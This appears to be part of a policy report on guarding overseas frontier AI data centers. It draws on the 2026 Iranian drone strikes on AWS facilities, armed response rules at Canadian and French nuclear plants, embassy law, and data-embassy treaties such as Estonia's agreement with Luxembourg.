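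They also doubted whether commercial standards would be enough in either country as AI improved and state-backed attackers adapted. Customers use AI chips remotely, so a guard beside the racks would also not see them being misused. CSIS pointed out that somebody could divert computing power while the chips themselves remained secure.

In the UAE, the national security adviser issues the rules on which employees may carry weapons at vital facilities. The adviser is Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the president's brother, who also controls G42, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. A foreign tenant that wanted its own armed guards on the campus would therefore need approval under rules issued by the man who controls its landlord, G42. This could speed up a request that G42 supported, but a tenant in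 a dispute with G42 would have few other officials to turn to.

### The drone strikes of March 1, 2026

The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran in February 2026. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host American forces, hitting airports, ports and residential areas, according to Profit's *Amazon's cloud unit says drone strikes damaged UAE, Bahrain facilities* (2026), another Reuters report.

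On March 1, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, lost power at a data center in the UAE. AWS first said that "objects" had struck the building, causing sparks and a fire. The next day it attributed the damage to drones, in a statement quoted in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*. Drones had directly struck two AWS facilities in the UAE, and a nearby drone strike had damaged a third in Bahrain.

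The strikes damaged the buildings' structure and disrupted their power supply. They knocked out two of the three "availability zones" in the AWS region in the UAE, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. These zones are groups of data centers meant to fail independently, so that customers can keep working if one zone goes down. Separate zones protect well against a fire or a broken transformer, but an attacker with several drones can hit more than one zone on the same night.

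Customers across the region lost banking, payment, ride-sharing and food delivery services, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. The US military ran Anthropic's Claude, an AI model, on AWS for unclassified work, but did not disclose whether the strikes had affected it.

AWS warned that recovery would take a long time because of the physical damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Six months later, AWS services in the region were still disrupted.

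The Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centers, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies. Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon's cloud infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware, so owners of other American data centers in the Gulf could not dismiss the damage as accidental. Drones caused damage in two countries at once, so a neighboring Gulf state may be a poor choice for a backup site.

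### The threat to Stargate UAE

Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps then named 18 technology companies as "legitimate targets", including Cisco, Oracle, Nvidia and G42, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026). All four are partners in Stargate UAE.

On April 3 the Iranian spokesman Ebrahim Zolfaghari threatened the campus in a video. He said that if the United States attacked Iran's power facilities, Iran would destroy power plants, energy infrastructure and communications facilities belonging to Israel and to companies with American shareholders. According to TechSpot, the video zoomed in on an apparently empty area of Abu Dhabi on Google Maps, then showed a night-vision image of the site and photographs of several chief executives.

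The campus's location had not been public. Two people familiar with the project later confirmed to Reuters that it was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and had already been an Iranian target. A construction project of that size is hard to hide from a country with satellite images, even if the owner keeps the site off public maps.

A ceasefire followed within days, but Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) argued that the targets remained active and the threat was more than rhetoric, because Iran had already struck commercial data centers. The danger had not passed by August, when the UAE's defence ministry publicized the readiness of its air defences after an Iranian missile alert (Pavithran, *UAE defence showcases readiness to safeguard national sovereignty amid regional tensions*, 2026).

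### Why guards cannot stop drones and missiles

Fences and other ground barriers do not delay a drone, because it flies over them. At 180 kilometres an hour, it covers the last kilometre in 20 seconds, and a ballistic missile would arrive much faster. A guard who saw the drone coming would have time to shout a warning but not to bring help, and a pistol is close to useless against a small, fast target in the dark.

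The defender has to detect the drone far away and already have something in position to jam it or shoot it down. It has to stop the drone well outside the fence, because the Bahrain facility was damaged even though no drone hit it directly.

A guard licence in the UAE does not cover interceptor missiles or military jammers. These would very probably count as military materiel, which needs a separate licence under the 2019 weapons decree. The decree lets private companies apply for one if their work requires it, so a site owner could conceivably buy a jammer legally.

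The company could not run an air defence even if it owned the equipment. Its operators would need radar warnings from a wide area, a way to identify friendly aircraft, and permission to fire over other people's land, where debris might kill somebody. Near a busy military base, a mistake could bring down an Emirati or American aircraft. The armed forces therefore have to decide when to fire and at what.

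Air defence does not replace guards either. Guards at the door are still needed to stop a technician from walking out with the model weights. An owner that spent its whole security budget on defence against drones could leave this easier route open.

### A campus spread across the country

Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that by September 2026 the UAE was quietly revising its plans for the campus. The first phase would probably go ahead at the original site with some protection against air attack. The rest would probably become a network of data centers around the country instead of a single 26-square-kilometre complex.

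Officials were considering building some facilities underground and putting the most sensitive ones, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. Three of the sources said the redesign included interceptors and electronic jamming equipment. Another expected blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. In replies carried by The Straits Times, G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details, and OpenAI reported "good progress" on infrastructure. Neither company confirmed the changes.

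Spreading out the campus would limit the damage from any one strike. But ten smaller sites may need ten sets of air defences instead of the one needed for a single large complex, and interceptors are scarce in a war. The government might defend only some of the sites, so each tenant would want to know whether its building would be defended.

Dispersal would also complicate ordinary guarding. The UAE's mountains run through the emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, so a security company licensed in Abu Dhabi would need another licence to guard a data center there. But a data hall inside a mountain might have only a few entrances, which would make it easier to guard.

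Even a data center inside a mountain stops working if it loses electricity for long enough, and Iran's April threat also covered power plants. Siemens Energy has begun redesigning power plants in the Gulf to withstand drones, using lessons from Ukraine (Gnana, 2026, *Siemens Energy redesigns Gulf power plants to withstand drone attacks*). Before moving in, a foreign AI company should ask whether the air defences that cover its servers also cover the plant that powers them.

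## Armed protection of nuclear plants outside the United States

Governments require nuclear plants to have a response strong enough to defeat an armed attack. Canada makes plant operators keep an armed force on site unless they can show that they don't need one. France stations gendarmes inside its plants and bills EDF, the electricity company that runs them. Both systems contain useful ideas for AI data centers, but they were designed for the danger of a radiation release, which a data center does not pose.

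### What the treaty and the IAEA ask for

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material is a treaty against the theft and sabotage of nuclear material. Its amended text, published by the UK government, also covers nuclear facilities used for peaceful purposes. Under this text, responsibility for physical protection within a country "rests entirely with that State", so the host state remains responsible even if a foreign company runs the plant.

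According to the European Commission (2006), each state must set up a system of physical protection, pass laws for it, and name an authority to apply them. It must also apply 12 fundamental principles. These duties do not require the state to supply the guards itself, so Canada can meet them by ordering operators to keep armed guards and checking that they do.

The IAEA's recommendations, known as INFCIRC/225, give more detailed advice. The IAEA issued the first version in 1972, and the current one is the fifth revision, according to *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13* (Lackner, 2025). A sixth is in preparation. NTI argues that rapid technological change has intensified the threats to nuclear sites since the fifth revision appeared.

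The recommendations accept that some countries do not arm guards, but call for compensating measures in those cases. Stronger barriers or a faster outside response could compensate. According to training slides published by BRIN, Indonesia's national research agency, armed guards do much the same work as unarmed ones but can use their weapons in self-defense. A site with armed guards may therefore still have no response force.

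INFCIRC/225 is not binding by itself, but some bilateral agreements make it binding on nuclear material supplied under them, as the Australian government paper *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document* explains. A US export regulation reproduced by FindLaw similarly requires physical security in the receiving country to be at least comparable to the IAEA recommendations. A supplier country can thus influence how a host state protects a site without sending its own guards.

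### Canada: an armed force kept by the operator

Canada replaced its nuclear security rules on October 30, 2025. The new *Nuclear Security Regulations* (Canada Gazette, 2025) are strictest for "high-security sites", which produce, process, use or store nuclear material in the two most sensitive categories.

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the national regulator, must identify people or groups that may have the capability, motivation and intent to sabotage such a site or steal its material. The result is called the design basis threat. The regulator must tell each operator what it contains, and the operator must design its security against it.

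The operator also assesses the threats to its own site at least once every five years and reviews the assessment every year. The assessment can identify local problems that a national list would not include, such as a new road that brings vehicles closer to the fence.

The operator must meet the standard of an "effective intervention", one that is timely and powerful enough to prevent theft. The intervention must also prevent sabotage in areas where an attack would endanger people's health or safety. Where the effects would be less severe, preventing or mitigating the sabotage is enough.

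A high-security site normally needs an armed response force stationed there permanently. The operator can use its own nuclear security officers or retain police officers or soldiers. If it uses its own officers, every member of the force must be authorized to carry firearms in Canada, and trained and qualified to use them.

The regulations require the operator to equip its officers to intervene effectively against the regulator's design basis threat, but they do not specify the number of officers or the type of guns. If that threat includes attackers with rifles, it would be hard to justify giving the force only handguns. Because the operator has to maintain and equip the force itself, the cost falls on the plant rather than the police budget.

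Nuclear security officers patrol, search people and vehicles, and track, apprehend and detain intruders. Their continuing training must cover the use of force. These duties do not make them police officers. The regulations require a powerful response, but that requirement does not itself authorize officers to shoot.

An operator can do without an on-site force if its other measures still ensure an effective intervention. It must notify the regulator at least 90 days beforehand and explain how those measures will work. Enough trained and equipped outside responders must also be available.

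Armed police must reach raiders before the barriers give way. Suppose the barriers hold for 25 minutes after detection, and the police need 18 minutes to arrive and another five to enter the building. That leaves two minutes to spare. A blocked road could use up that margin, so the operator would do better to add stronger doors or keep its own force.

The operator must justify such numbers in its licence application. The application has to analyze the routes attackers might take and the response times, and estimate the delay from every relevant barrier, with supporting data.

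Canada's older rules, the *Nuclear Security Regulations* (2000), defined an off-site response force as a local, provincial or federal police service. The new definition includes military units and other people capable of an effective intervention. It seems to allow an armed force that is neither police nor military, though its members would still need lawful authority to carry guns.

RRI Canada's *Advancing Small Modular Reactor Security* describes the revision as a move toward performance-based rules. The revision removes detailed requirements that could hinder small modular reactors, a newer and smaller type of nuclear plant. A performance standard could suit a small site with thick walls and few entrances, where a large permanent force may add little protection. But it relies more on the operator's calculations, and a regulator that lacks the expertise to challenge them could approve a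 site with too few armed responders.

### France: gendarmes inside the plant

France's gendarmerie is a military force that does police work, mostly outside the big cities. Its specialized protection platoons, known by the French initials PSPG, began guarding nuclear sites in 2009. They replaced a type of gendarmerie unit that had existed since 1980.

By January 2013 there were platoons at 19 power stations and at Creys-Malville, a site being dismantled, according to a report to the Assemblée nationale on the gendarmerie's 2015 budget. They had 882 gendarmes in all, or about 40 to 50 at each site. Gendarmerie nationale (2025) still listed the platoons among the gendarmerie's intervention units.

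The platoons must neutralize terrorists or at least pin them down as early as possible. A classified directive approved by the prime minister describes the threats they prepare for, much as Canada's design basis threat does.

The gendarmes' training is close to that of a counter-terrorist unit. Members of the GIGN, the gendarmerie's elite intervention group, train each platoon at its own plant and return every two years for refresher courses. Some gendarmes also train as marksmen or learn to deal with explosives or pilot boats. EDF teaches them about industrial hazards and radiation.

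EDF still has private guards. The platoon commander works every day with the plant director, EDF's head of site protection and the manager of the security contractor. Private guards can therefore handle routine security while the gendarmes prepare for an armed attack.

EDF repays everything the gendarmerie spends on the platoons. In 2013 this came to €74.7 million:

- €57.1 million for pay and pensions
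- €9.9 million for running costs
- €3.8 million for equipment
- €3.9 million for grants to local authorities that built barracks for the gendarmes.

The cost averages about €3.7 million per site, or €85,000 per gendarme. At a rural site, protection may require paying for barracks as well as salaries.

EDF pays for the gendarmes under a contract with the gendarmerie that also sets their conditions of service. A separate classified protocol covers operations. Under that protocol and the chain of command, the state, rather than EDF, makes decisions about an attack.

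### Who takes command during a raid

The platoon protecting a French nuclear plant normally works under the functional authority of the plant director. During an armed raid, the state takes command.

The platoon alerts the GIGN and intervenes at once, under the GIGN's tactical control. The prefect has overall authority. Under the prefect, the department's gendarmerie commander coordinates the forces at and around the plant. If other local gendarmes go inside, they come under the platoon commander, who knows the buildings.

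If the threat is large enough, GIGN teams travel to the plant, by helicopter if necessary, and take command of all the forces inside when they arrive. The plant director can advise them about dangerous equipment but cannot order them to save a particular machine.

At a Canadian plant, the operator's own force might have to fight alongside the police. The regulations require a signed agreement on each force's role and on how the two will respond together and communicate. Members of the police force must also visit the plant every year. The regulations do not name one commander for every site.

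A Canadian operator therefore has more room to negotiate than EDF does, but its arrangements can also fail in more ways. If two forces use different radios or disagree about who is in charge, they could lose the time gained by barriers that slow attackers. An AI company that combines private guards with host-state forces would face the same risk.

### What break-ins and exercises show

French environmental activists have repeatedly tried to enter nuclear plants and have sometimes succeeded. Critics have treated these intrusions as proof that the plants are badly protected. The report to the Assemblée nationale argues that these critics misunderstand what the gendarmes are doing.

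When somebody crosses the fence, the platoon treats it as a terrorist attack. It gathers around the parts of the plant whose loss would be most dangerous, instead of chasing people near the fence. The gendarmes arrest the intruders only after deciding that they are not terrorists and that those parts of the plant are safe. This can take "quelques longues minutes" (a few long minutes), according to the report.

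The tactic makes sense on a large site. Cattenom, near the border with Luxembourg, covers 415 hectares. If each round-the-clock post takes five people to staff, a platoon of 45 would have roughly nine on duty at a time. Nine gendarmes cannot watch the whole fence, and chasing a protester could draw them away from the reactor while somebody else attacked it.

Still, the gendarmerie could use this argument to present any slow arrest as a success. A better measure would be whether the gendarmes reached the vital points before the activists could have. The report gives no times or distances, so outsiders can't check this. Intrusions by unarmed activists also test fences and alarms much better than they test a platoon's ability to defeat armed attackers.

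A data center would need to adapt the tactic, because responders gathered around the servers might leave saboteurs free to wreck transformers or cooling equipment outside the building. The owner should identify the vital equipment before construction and, where possible, put it all behind the same barriers.

Exercises can test more of the response than a protest does. The French energy ministry's senior defence and security official organizes a security exercise at nuclear sites every 12 to 18 months, and the GIGN runs its own training there. In Canada, operators hold a drill at least once every 30 days and a larger exercise with the outside force every two years. They must send the regulator a record of the larger exercise within 180 days, including any corrections it showed were needed.

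A foreign AI company could require similar exercises in its agreement with the host state, but they are limited evidence of how a guard force would perform in a real attack. Nobody in an exercise faces a real gunman, and a force that knows roughly when it will be tested can prepare. Canadian operators, for example, hold an exercise every two years and must notify the regulator at least four months ahead. Exercises are more useful for finding problems such as a locked gate, a dead radio or a missing key than for predicting who would win a gunfight.

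IAEA experts reviewed the Gravelines plant in November 2011 at France's request. The report to parliament describes the review as international approval of the French model. Outside experts may notice weaknesses that people at the plant have stopped seeing, but a visit to one plant cannot show how 20 platoons would perform in an attack.

### Why governments put armed responders at plants

The French government strengthened the platoons in several stages. According to an earlier government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, there were 18 platoons of 38 gendarmes each. The gendarmerie planned to add staff, issue stun guns and improve cooperation with other units, partly to respond better to intrusions. In late 2011 the prime minister ordered stronger physical barriers at the plants.

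A stun gun lets a gendarme stop an unarmed protester whom he could not lawfully shoot.

Two more platoons and 122 extra gendarmes brought the French force guarding nuclear plants to 882 gendarmes in 2013. After the November 2015 terrorist attacks in Paris, the gendarmerie strengthened its protection of every plant, according to the interior ministry's 2016 answer to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 91228*. The government also planned to add more people and equipment in 2016 and 2017.

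A law of June 2015 had already created a specific offence of intruding at a nuclear site. The interior ministry hoped it would help distinguish terrorists from protesters and respond to them differently. The law does not help a gendarme identify an intruder in the dark, but it may reduce the number of intruders by deterring some protesters.

France created the platoons without waiting for terrorists to damage a reactor. The government considered the plants vital to the country, and attacks elsewhere were enough to justify more protection. This reasoning would be much less convincing for a data center whose work could move to another site within hours.

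In 2014, according to the report to the Assemblée nationale, Belgium and Switzerland relied on armed response forces from outside their nuclear plants and had no real means of response inside. Secrecy makes detailed comparisons difficult, according to the same report, and its description is more than ten years old, so it may not apply to Belgian and Swiss plants today.

Drones are the latest source of pressure on governments. In September 2026, after unidentified drones flew over Luxembourg, Greenpeace Luxembourg urged its government to ask France how well the Cattenom plant was protected against drones and sabotage. RTL Today's *Greenpeace calls for review of infrastructure protection at Cattenom power plant* (2026) reports that the group wanted the plant shut down if the protection was inadequate. In France, the air force is responsible for air security, rather than the platoon at the plant.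 The drone strikes in the Gulf showed why a data center would need the same division of responsibility.

### Rules that a data center could borrow

A design basis threat would help most at the start of a project. Without one, an AI company might plan for two burglars because they are cheap to stop, while the host state's intelligence service worries about a trained team with explosives. If the government shared its assessment, the company and the police could prepare for the same attack.

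A host state may not want a foreign company's managers to know which attacks its police expect, and France classifies its directive on these threats. The state could disclose only the planning assumptions, such as the number of attackers, their weapons and whether an employee is helping them. Security-cleared staff could handle the rest of the information. Canada already requires clearances for access to the protected areas of its most sensitive nuclear sites.

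A licensing requirement would also stop owners from treating armed protection as optional. Suppose the foreign company wants to build its data center in Canada, and the government requires licences for frontier AI sites. Before moving in any model weights, the company might have to show that its barriers would delay attackers until an armed force arrived. If a critical alarm later failed, the company would immediately have to provide equally effective protection by other means, as Canadian nuclear operators already must.

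The government would still need to decide who provides the armed guards. It could follow its own nuclear rules and let the company keep an armed force, or follow France and station public officers at the site. Without either option, the company could not meet a licence duty to provide an armed response, because weapons law would forbid it to arm its guards.

A country that exports advanced AI chips could require the receiving country to meet a published standard of physical protection, as the United States does for nuclear exports. The exporter could enforce this more easily before delivery than afterwards. The requirement would also need a suitable standard to refer to, and the IAEA's recommendations deal with nuclear material, not model weights.

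France's arrangement with EDF offers a model for funding armed protection. A contract for full reimbursement would answer the objection that taxpayers should not pay to guard a rich company's property. But France took more than three years to put platoons at all 20 sites, even though it already had a gendarmerie and an earlier type of nuclear unit.

### The difference that radiation makes

Canada's regulations define sabotage as a deliberate act that could affect the environment or people's health or safety through radiation. According to the European Commission, the amended Convention uses a similar test for which buildings it covers. Destroying a data center's cooling system would stop the servers and cost customers money, but it would not expose anyone to radiation, so the nuclear rules give a host state no duty to protect the data center.

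Radiation is also why the nuclear rules require prevention of the worst sabotage, since starting another reactor would not undo a large release. An AI company can often continue its work at a second data center, so a government might reasonably pay for backup capacity before paying for a permanent armed force. This argument is weaker for a site whose computing cannot be replaced quickly.

The comparison is closer for theft, because both a nuclear plant and a frontier AI site may hold something that a hostile group could steal and use to cause harm far away. Canada's definition of an effective intervention includes preventing unauthorized removal, even if the theft releases no radiation.

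But nuclear operators can detect a theft by counting and weighing their material. An AI company may not learn for weeks that a technician has copied its model weights, because copying leaves the originals in place.

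## Embassies, military bases and data embassies: guarding foreign property on host soil

Embassies and foreign military bases often have armed guards from their home country, but only with the host state's consent. Data embassies are server rooms that one government keeps in another country. Treaties stop the host's police from searching them, but the host still protects the building. A company has no diplomatic status, so its AI site could get treaty protection only if its home government negotiated that protection with the host state.

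### What the Vienna Convention gives an embassy

An embassy stands on the host state's territory, despite the popular belief that it is foreign soil. Under Article 22 of the Vienna Convention, reproduced in Centre for International Law's *1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961), the embassy is inviolable, which means that host-state agents may enter only with the consent of the head of the mission. The article has no exception for a fire or a crime. It also protects the building's contents from search and seizure.

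Article 22 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations gives the host state a "special duty" to take all appropriate steps to protect the embassy against intrusion and damage. The host chooses those steps, which could include posting armed police at the gate, sending patrols or closing the street. The ambassador cannot insist on a particular number of officers.

Article 41 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations requires everyone with diplomatic immunity to respect the host's laws, including its gun laws. An embassy guard who carries a pistol without permission may be immune from prosecution, but the host can expel him. The host can also require the embassy to keep its staff to a reasonable size. The Convention gives embassies no right to armed guards, so in practice governments agree with the host on how many guards they may have, what weapons the guards may carry and where.

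### Police, contractors and Marines at a US embassy

At a large US embassy, the host country's police guard the street. They can hold back a crowd, arrest attackers and call for more officers, and they may shoot only when that country's law allows it.

Local guards, usually from a contractor, check visitors, search vehicles and raise the alarm. They have no police powers and may carry guns only if local law allows it. In Tokyo, a contractor's guards would have to be unarmed at an embassy gate, just as they would at a data center.

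US Marines guard the inside of the embassy building. They protect the staff and secret material, and may use deadly force under American rules of engagement. But the detachments are small, and many minor posts have none. During an attack, the Marines try to hold the inner doors while staff destroy secret documents and wait for a response force, which the host country normally provides.

An AI company could copy the practice of destroying secrets before intruders get in. If it encrypted its stored model weights, staff could erase the keys within seconds, and raiders who reached the disks could not use the data on them.

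### Tehran, London and Benghazi

On November 4, 1979, militants overran the US embassy in Tehran, and the Iranian guards outside did not stop them. The embassy's staff and Marines held out behind locked doors for more than two hours and repeatedly asked the Iranian authorities for help, but none came.

In *United States Diplomatic and Consular Staff in Tehran* (1980), the International Court of Justice held that the militants had not acted for the state when they attacked, but that Iran, by doing nothing, had broken its duty to protect the embassy. Once Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's leader, endorsed the occupation, the Court treated it as Iran's own act. It ordered Iran to release the hostages, but Iran, which had refused to take part in the case, ignored the order. The last 52 hostages went free in January 1981, after 444 days, under a deal that Algeria had brokered.

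An embassy's inviolability can also protect someone who shoots from inside it. On April 17, 1984, somebody fired from the Libyan embassy in London at demonstrators outside, killing a police officer, Yvonne Fletcher, and wounding several demonstrators. British police surrounded the building but did not enter. The United Kingdom broke off diplomatic relations, and the people inside flew home ten days after the shooting. No criminal court has convicted anyone of the murder.

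A government asked to keep its police out of an AI site will remember this case, because if it agreed and a guard then shot a protester from a window, the police would need the site's permission to enter and collect the gun.

The US post in Benghazi, Libya, was a temporary residential facility rather than an embassy, and the United States had never officially notified the Libyan government of it, according to the Accountability Review Board, which investigated the attack there for the State Department. Because of the post's unusual status, the security standards for regular posts also did not cover it.

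The Benghazi post had no Marines and depended on a few American security agents, unarmed contract guards, and armed members of a local militia, the February 17 Martyrs' Brigade. The militiamen had recently stopped escorting the post's vehicles in a dispute over pay and hours. When attackers stormed the compound on September 11, 2012, the local guards put up little resistance. Ambassador Christopher Stevens and three other Americans died in the attacks that night. The Board concluded that reliance on the local guards had been misplaced.

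A formal notification would probably not have saved the Benghazi post, because Libya's government was too weak to protect it. But Benghazi still shows the risk to any company that opens a site before settling its legal status and armed protection.

### Soldiers on foreign bases

Foreign troops get a much clearer exception from local gun laws. Status-of-forces agreements between countries set out the legal position of visiting troops. Under the 1951 NATO agreement, members of a visiting force may carry arms if their orders authorize it. Their government must give "sympathetic consideration" to the host's requests about this, but the host has no veto. If a soldier on guard shoots somebody in the course of official duty, the soldier's own state has the first right to prosecute.

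In the United Kingdom, the Visiting Forces Act 1952 lets visiting forces try their own members on British soil and generally bars British courts from trying offences those members commit on duty. It also lets the government extend British forces' legal exemptions to visiting forces. American sentries can therefore carry rifles on guard duty, although private guards in the country cannot get pistols.

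The NATO rule on carrying arms covers members of the armed forces, not the civilians who work for them, so a company could not arm its guards simply by signing a contract with a visiting army.

The Japanese government hires local civilians to work for US forces in Japan, and some of them are armed guards on US bases. The 1960 US-Japan status-of-forces agreement lets the United States take all measures necessary for "safeguarding and control" inside the areas it uses. Permission to carry a gun depends on the place, so a base guard could not take his pistol to a second job at a data center in Tokyo.

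A home government could in theory let an AI company build on one of its bases abroad, which soldiers already guard. The host country would have to accept a commercial data center on land it had provided for defence, and it might ask why foreign soldiers should protect a private company's property in peacetime. The base might also be a target, as Al Dhafra was in Iran's war with the United States.

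### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

Estonia runs much of its government online and wanted a copy of its essential systems abroad in case somebody destroyed the originals. In June 2017 it signed an agreement with Luxembourg to keep one there. The text appears in the bill that asked Luxembourg's parliament to approve the agreement, Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation du „Agreement between the Grand Duchy* (2017).

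Article 3 bars every Luxembourg official, including police and soldiers, from entering the premises without Estonia's approval. Unlike the Vienna Convention, it presumes approval in a fire or another emergency that endangers safety and needs immediate protective measures. An armed raid would very likely qualify, so the police could follow the raiders in without asking Estonia first. The exception is useful for a site with no armed force of its own, but it also gives a dishonest host a pretext to enter.

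Under Article 4, Luxembourg must take all appropriate measures against intrusion and damage. Measures are sufficient if they match the protection Luxembourg gives itself. This standard is easier to check than the vague duty in the Vienna Convention, because Estonia can compare its server room with Luxembourg's own. According to the government's explanatory memorandum, the building's physical security will meet NATO standards.

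Articles 5 and 6 protect the contents of the data embassy. Estonia's equipment and licences are immune from every form of legal process, so a creditor with a court order could not take the servers. The data count as Estonian state archives, which nobody in Luxembourg may search or seize. Estonia may encrypt its communications and send storage devices by diplomatic courier.

The data embassy agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg does not mention guards or weapons. The memorandum states that the agreement gives individuals no privileges or immunities, and Luxembourg law applies where international and EU law leave a gap. An armed guard sent by Estonia would therefore need a Luxembourg gun permit, and a Luxembourg court could try the guard for shooting someone.

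According to the memorandum, Estonia's data embassy is not legally an embassy, and the Vienna Convention does not apply to it. Estonia has only the rights in the agreement, which either country can end with 24 months' notice. Estonia's chief information officer, Siim Sikkut, was therefore exaggerating when he described the arrangement as "our territory, our jurisdiction" (Euronews, 2019).

If the two governments disagree and negotiation fails, three arbitrators decide. Each side has two months to appoint one, and if the panel is incomplete after three months, either side can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to fill it. A dispute about rent can wait that long, but if police wrongly entered a room containing unencrypted model weights, someone could copy them before the first arbitrator was appointed.

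### Later models in Monaco, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia

Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026). The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes Monaco's agreement as a more limited version of the Estonian model, so it probably offers no better precedent for armed protection.

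Bahrain passed a statute in 2018 instead of negotiating a treaty with each country. The statute lets foreign law govern data in approved cloud facilities, and some data there can remain under Swiss law, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026). It determines which law applies to the data but does not protect the building. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guard targeted Amazon's Bahrain data center in March 2026 because the facility supported American military and intelligence work, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026).

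Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law would go further. The kingdom's communications regulator opened it for comment in April 2025. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes three kinds of hub, each of which could be a whole data center or a separate part of one:

- A Private Hub hosts data for a foreign government's sole use, under that government's law.
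- An Extended Hub belongs to an operator, such as a company, which can host its own services or those of its subscribers under foreign law.
- A Virtual Hub belongs to a Saudi-based provider, whose customers' data stay under the law of their home country.

Private and Extended Hubs need an agreement between Saudi Arabia and the foreign government. Virtual Hubs need no such agreement but get the least protection.

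Saudi Arabia would provide protection and resources for Private Hubs (Al Tamimi & Company, *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law*, 2025). Saudi authorities could enter a hub only to deal with critical threats such as a fire or a national emergency (O'Connell, *KSA*, 2025). Hub staff would also get privileges similar to those of diplomats, which Estonia's agreement does not offer.

An AI company would care most about Extended Hubs, but two law firms read the draft's treatment of them differently. Al Tamimi & Company write that the rules for Private Hubs also apply to Extended Hubs unless the parties agree otherwise. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) finds it much less clear whether a company's hub would get the same privileges. A company should insist that the agreement between the two governments settle this explicitly.

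None of these law firms mentions a right to bring armed guards. The kingdom's protection would presumably come from Saudi forces. A hub's staff might be immune from prosecution but still not be permitted to carry guns.

The Saudi cabinet could end an agreement on national security grounds or if the two countries no longer had diplomatic relations. The privileges of a Private or Extended Hub would continue for a period set in the agreement, while a Virtual Hub might get only 120 days. Four months is hardly enough time to move a large data center, though a company could delete its model weights in an afternoon.

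The draft had not become law by January 2026, according to Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026), and the World Economic Forum still called it a draft in May. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* also lists it as not enacted.

### What a treaty could do for an AI site

If the foreign company from the earlier examples wanted embassy-style protection for its data center in England, its home government would have to negotiate a separate treaty with the United Kingdom. Renting a wing of its home country's embassy would not work, because the Vienna Convention protects buildings used for the purposes of the mission, and running a commercial AI model is not one of those purposes.

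Several of the clauses could come from the Estonian agreement. British officials could enter only with consent or in an emergency, and courts could not order the seizure of the chips or the disks that hold the weights. The United Kingdom would have to protect the site to a stated standard. The company should ask for one it can measure, such as the number of minutes before armed police arrive, because the British government may have no comparable data center of its own.

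A clause on armed guards would need more detail than anything in the data embassy agreements. It would have to specify how many guards are allowed, which weapons they may have, where they may carry them, and which country's courts would try a guard who shot somebody. The guards would also need an agreed way to identify themselves, because police responding to an attack might otherwise mistake them for the attackers.

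The British government would then have to give the clause effect in domestic law. Ministers could probably approve the guards' pistols under their existing power to authorize prohibited weapons. Immunity from British courts would be a much bigger concession and would probably require a new Act of Parliament.

Even then, the guards could not shoot to protect the weights, because the United Kingdom cannot use a treaty with another country to escape its duties under the European Convention on Human Rights.

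Such a treaty would also not protect the company from a host that broke it. Iran held American diplomats prisoner in Tehran for more than a year, even though the United States had a treaty, a court judgment and Marines in the embassy. A host could also disrupt the site without entering it, by cutting the electricity, delaying permits for spare parts or refusing visas to engineers, so the treaty should cover these actions as well.

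The treaty does not cover attacks by a third state. An agreement between the United States and the United Arab Emirates, for example, would not bind Iran. Brookings concludes that an agreement with the host cannot guarantee the physical safety of computing infrastructure. The host could promise air defence, but the protection would depend on its interceptors.

### Proposals so far and the objections to them

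The current proposals mostly concern governments' own data and computing. Semafor reported that the Emirati company G42 was pitching digital embassies to foreign governments in January 2026. These are a broader version of data embassies that can also run live services or AI systems. The World Economic Forum's framework for such agreements, published in May, covers political commitment, legal basis, data management, technical safeguards and operating rules. It recommends clear terms on immunities and access, but armed guards are not among its main subjects.

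CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes the Emirati and Saudi proposals as open to firms as well as governments. But no one seems to have publicly proposed a treaty that would let a company keep its own armed guards at a frontier AI site.

One objection is that the host would give up control of some of its territory to benefit a private business. Estonia's server room in Luxembourg holds copies of state records, so Luxembourg has little reason to look inside. But a frontier AI site might use scarce electricity, break local law or run models that harm people in the host country, so the host would have good reason to inspect it. The treaty could allow inspections with notice and an escort, as long as inspectors stayed away from the model weights.

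The Tony Blair Institute warns that hosting a digital embassy could also draw a country into its guest's conflicts, and that the host cannot assume existing defence guarantees would cover the site. It recommends agreeing in advance who must protect the site and who must help after an attack. This is sensible, but a small host may find nobody willing to promise help.

The guest country also has reasons to hesitate before signing a treaty to protect a company's data center. Voters and allies might then expect it to defend the building. Brookings similarly warns that the United States could end up with new security commitments if too much of its AI computing moved abroad. A host could also use the site as leverage in an unrelated dispute, because moving it would cost so much.

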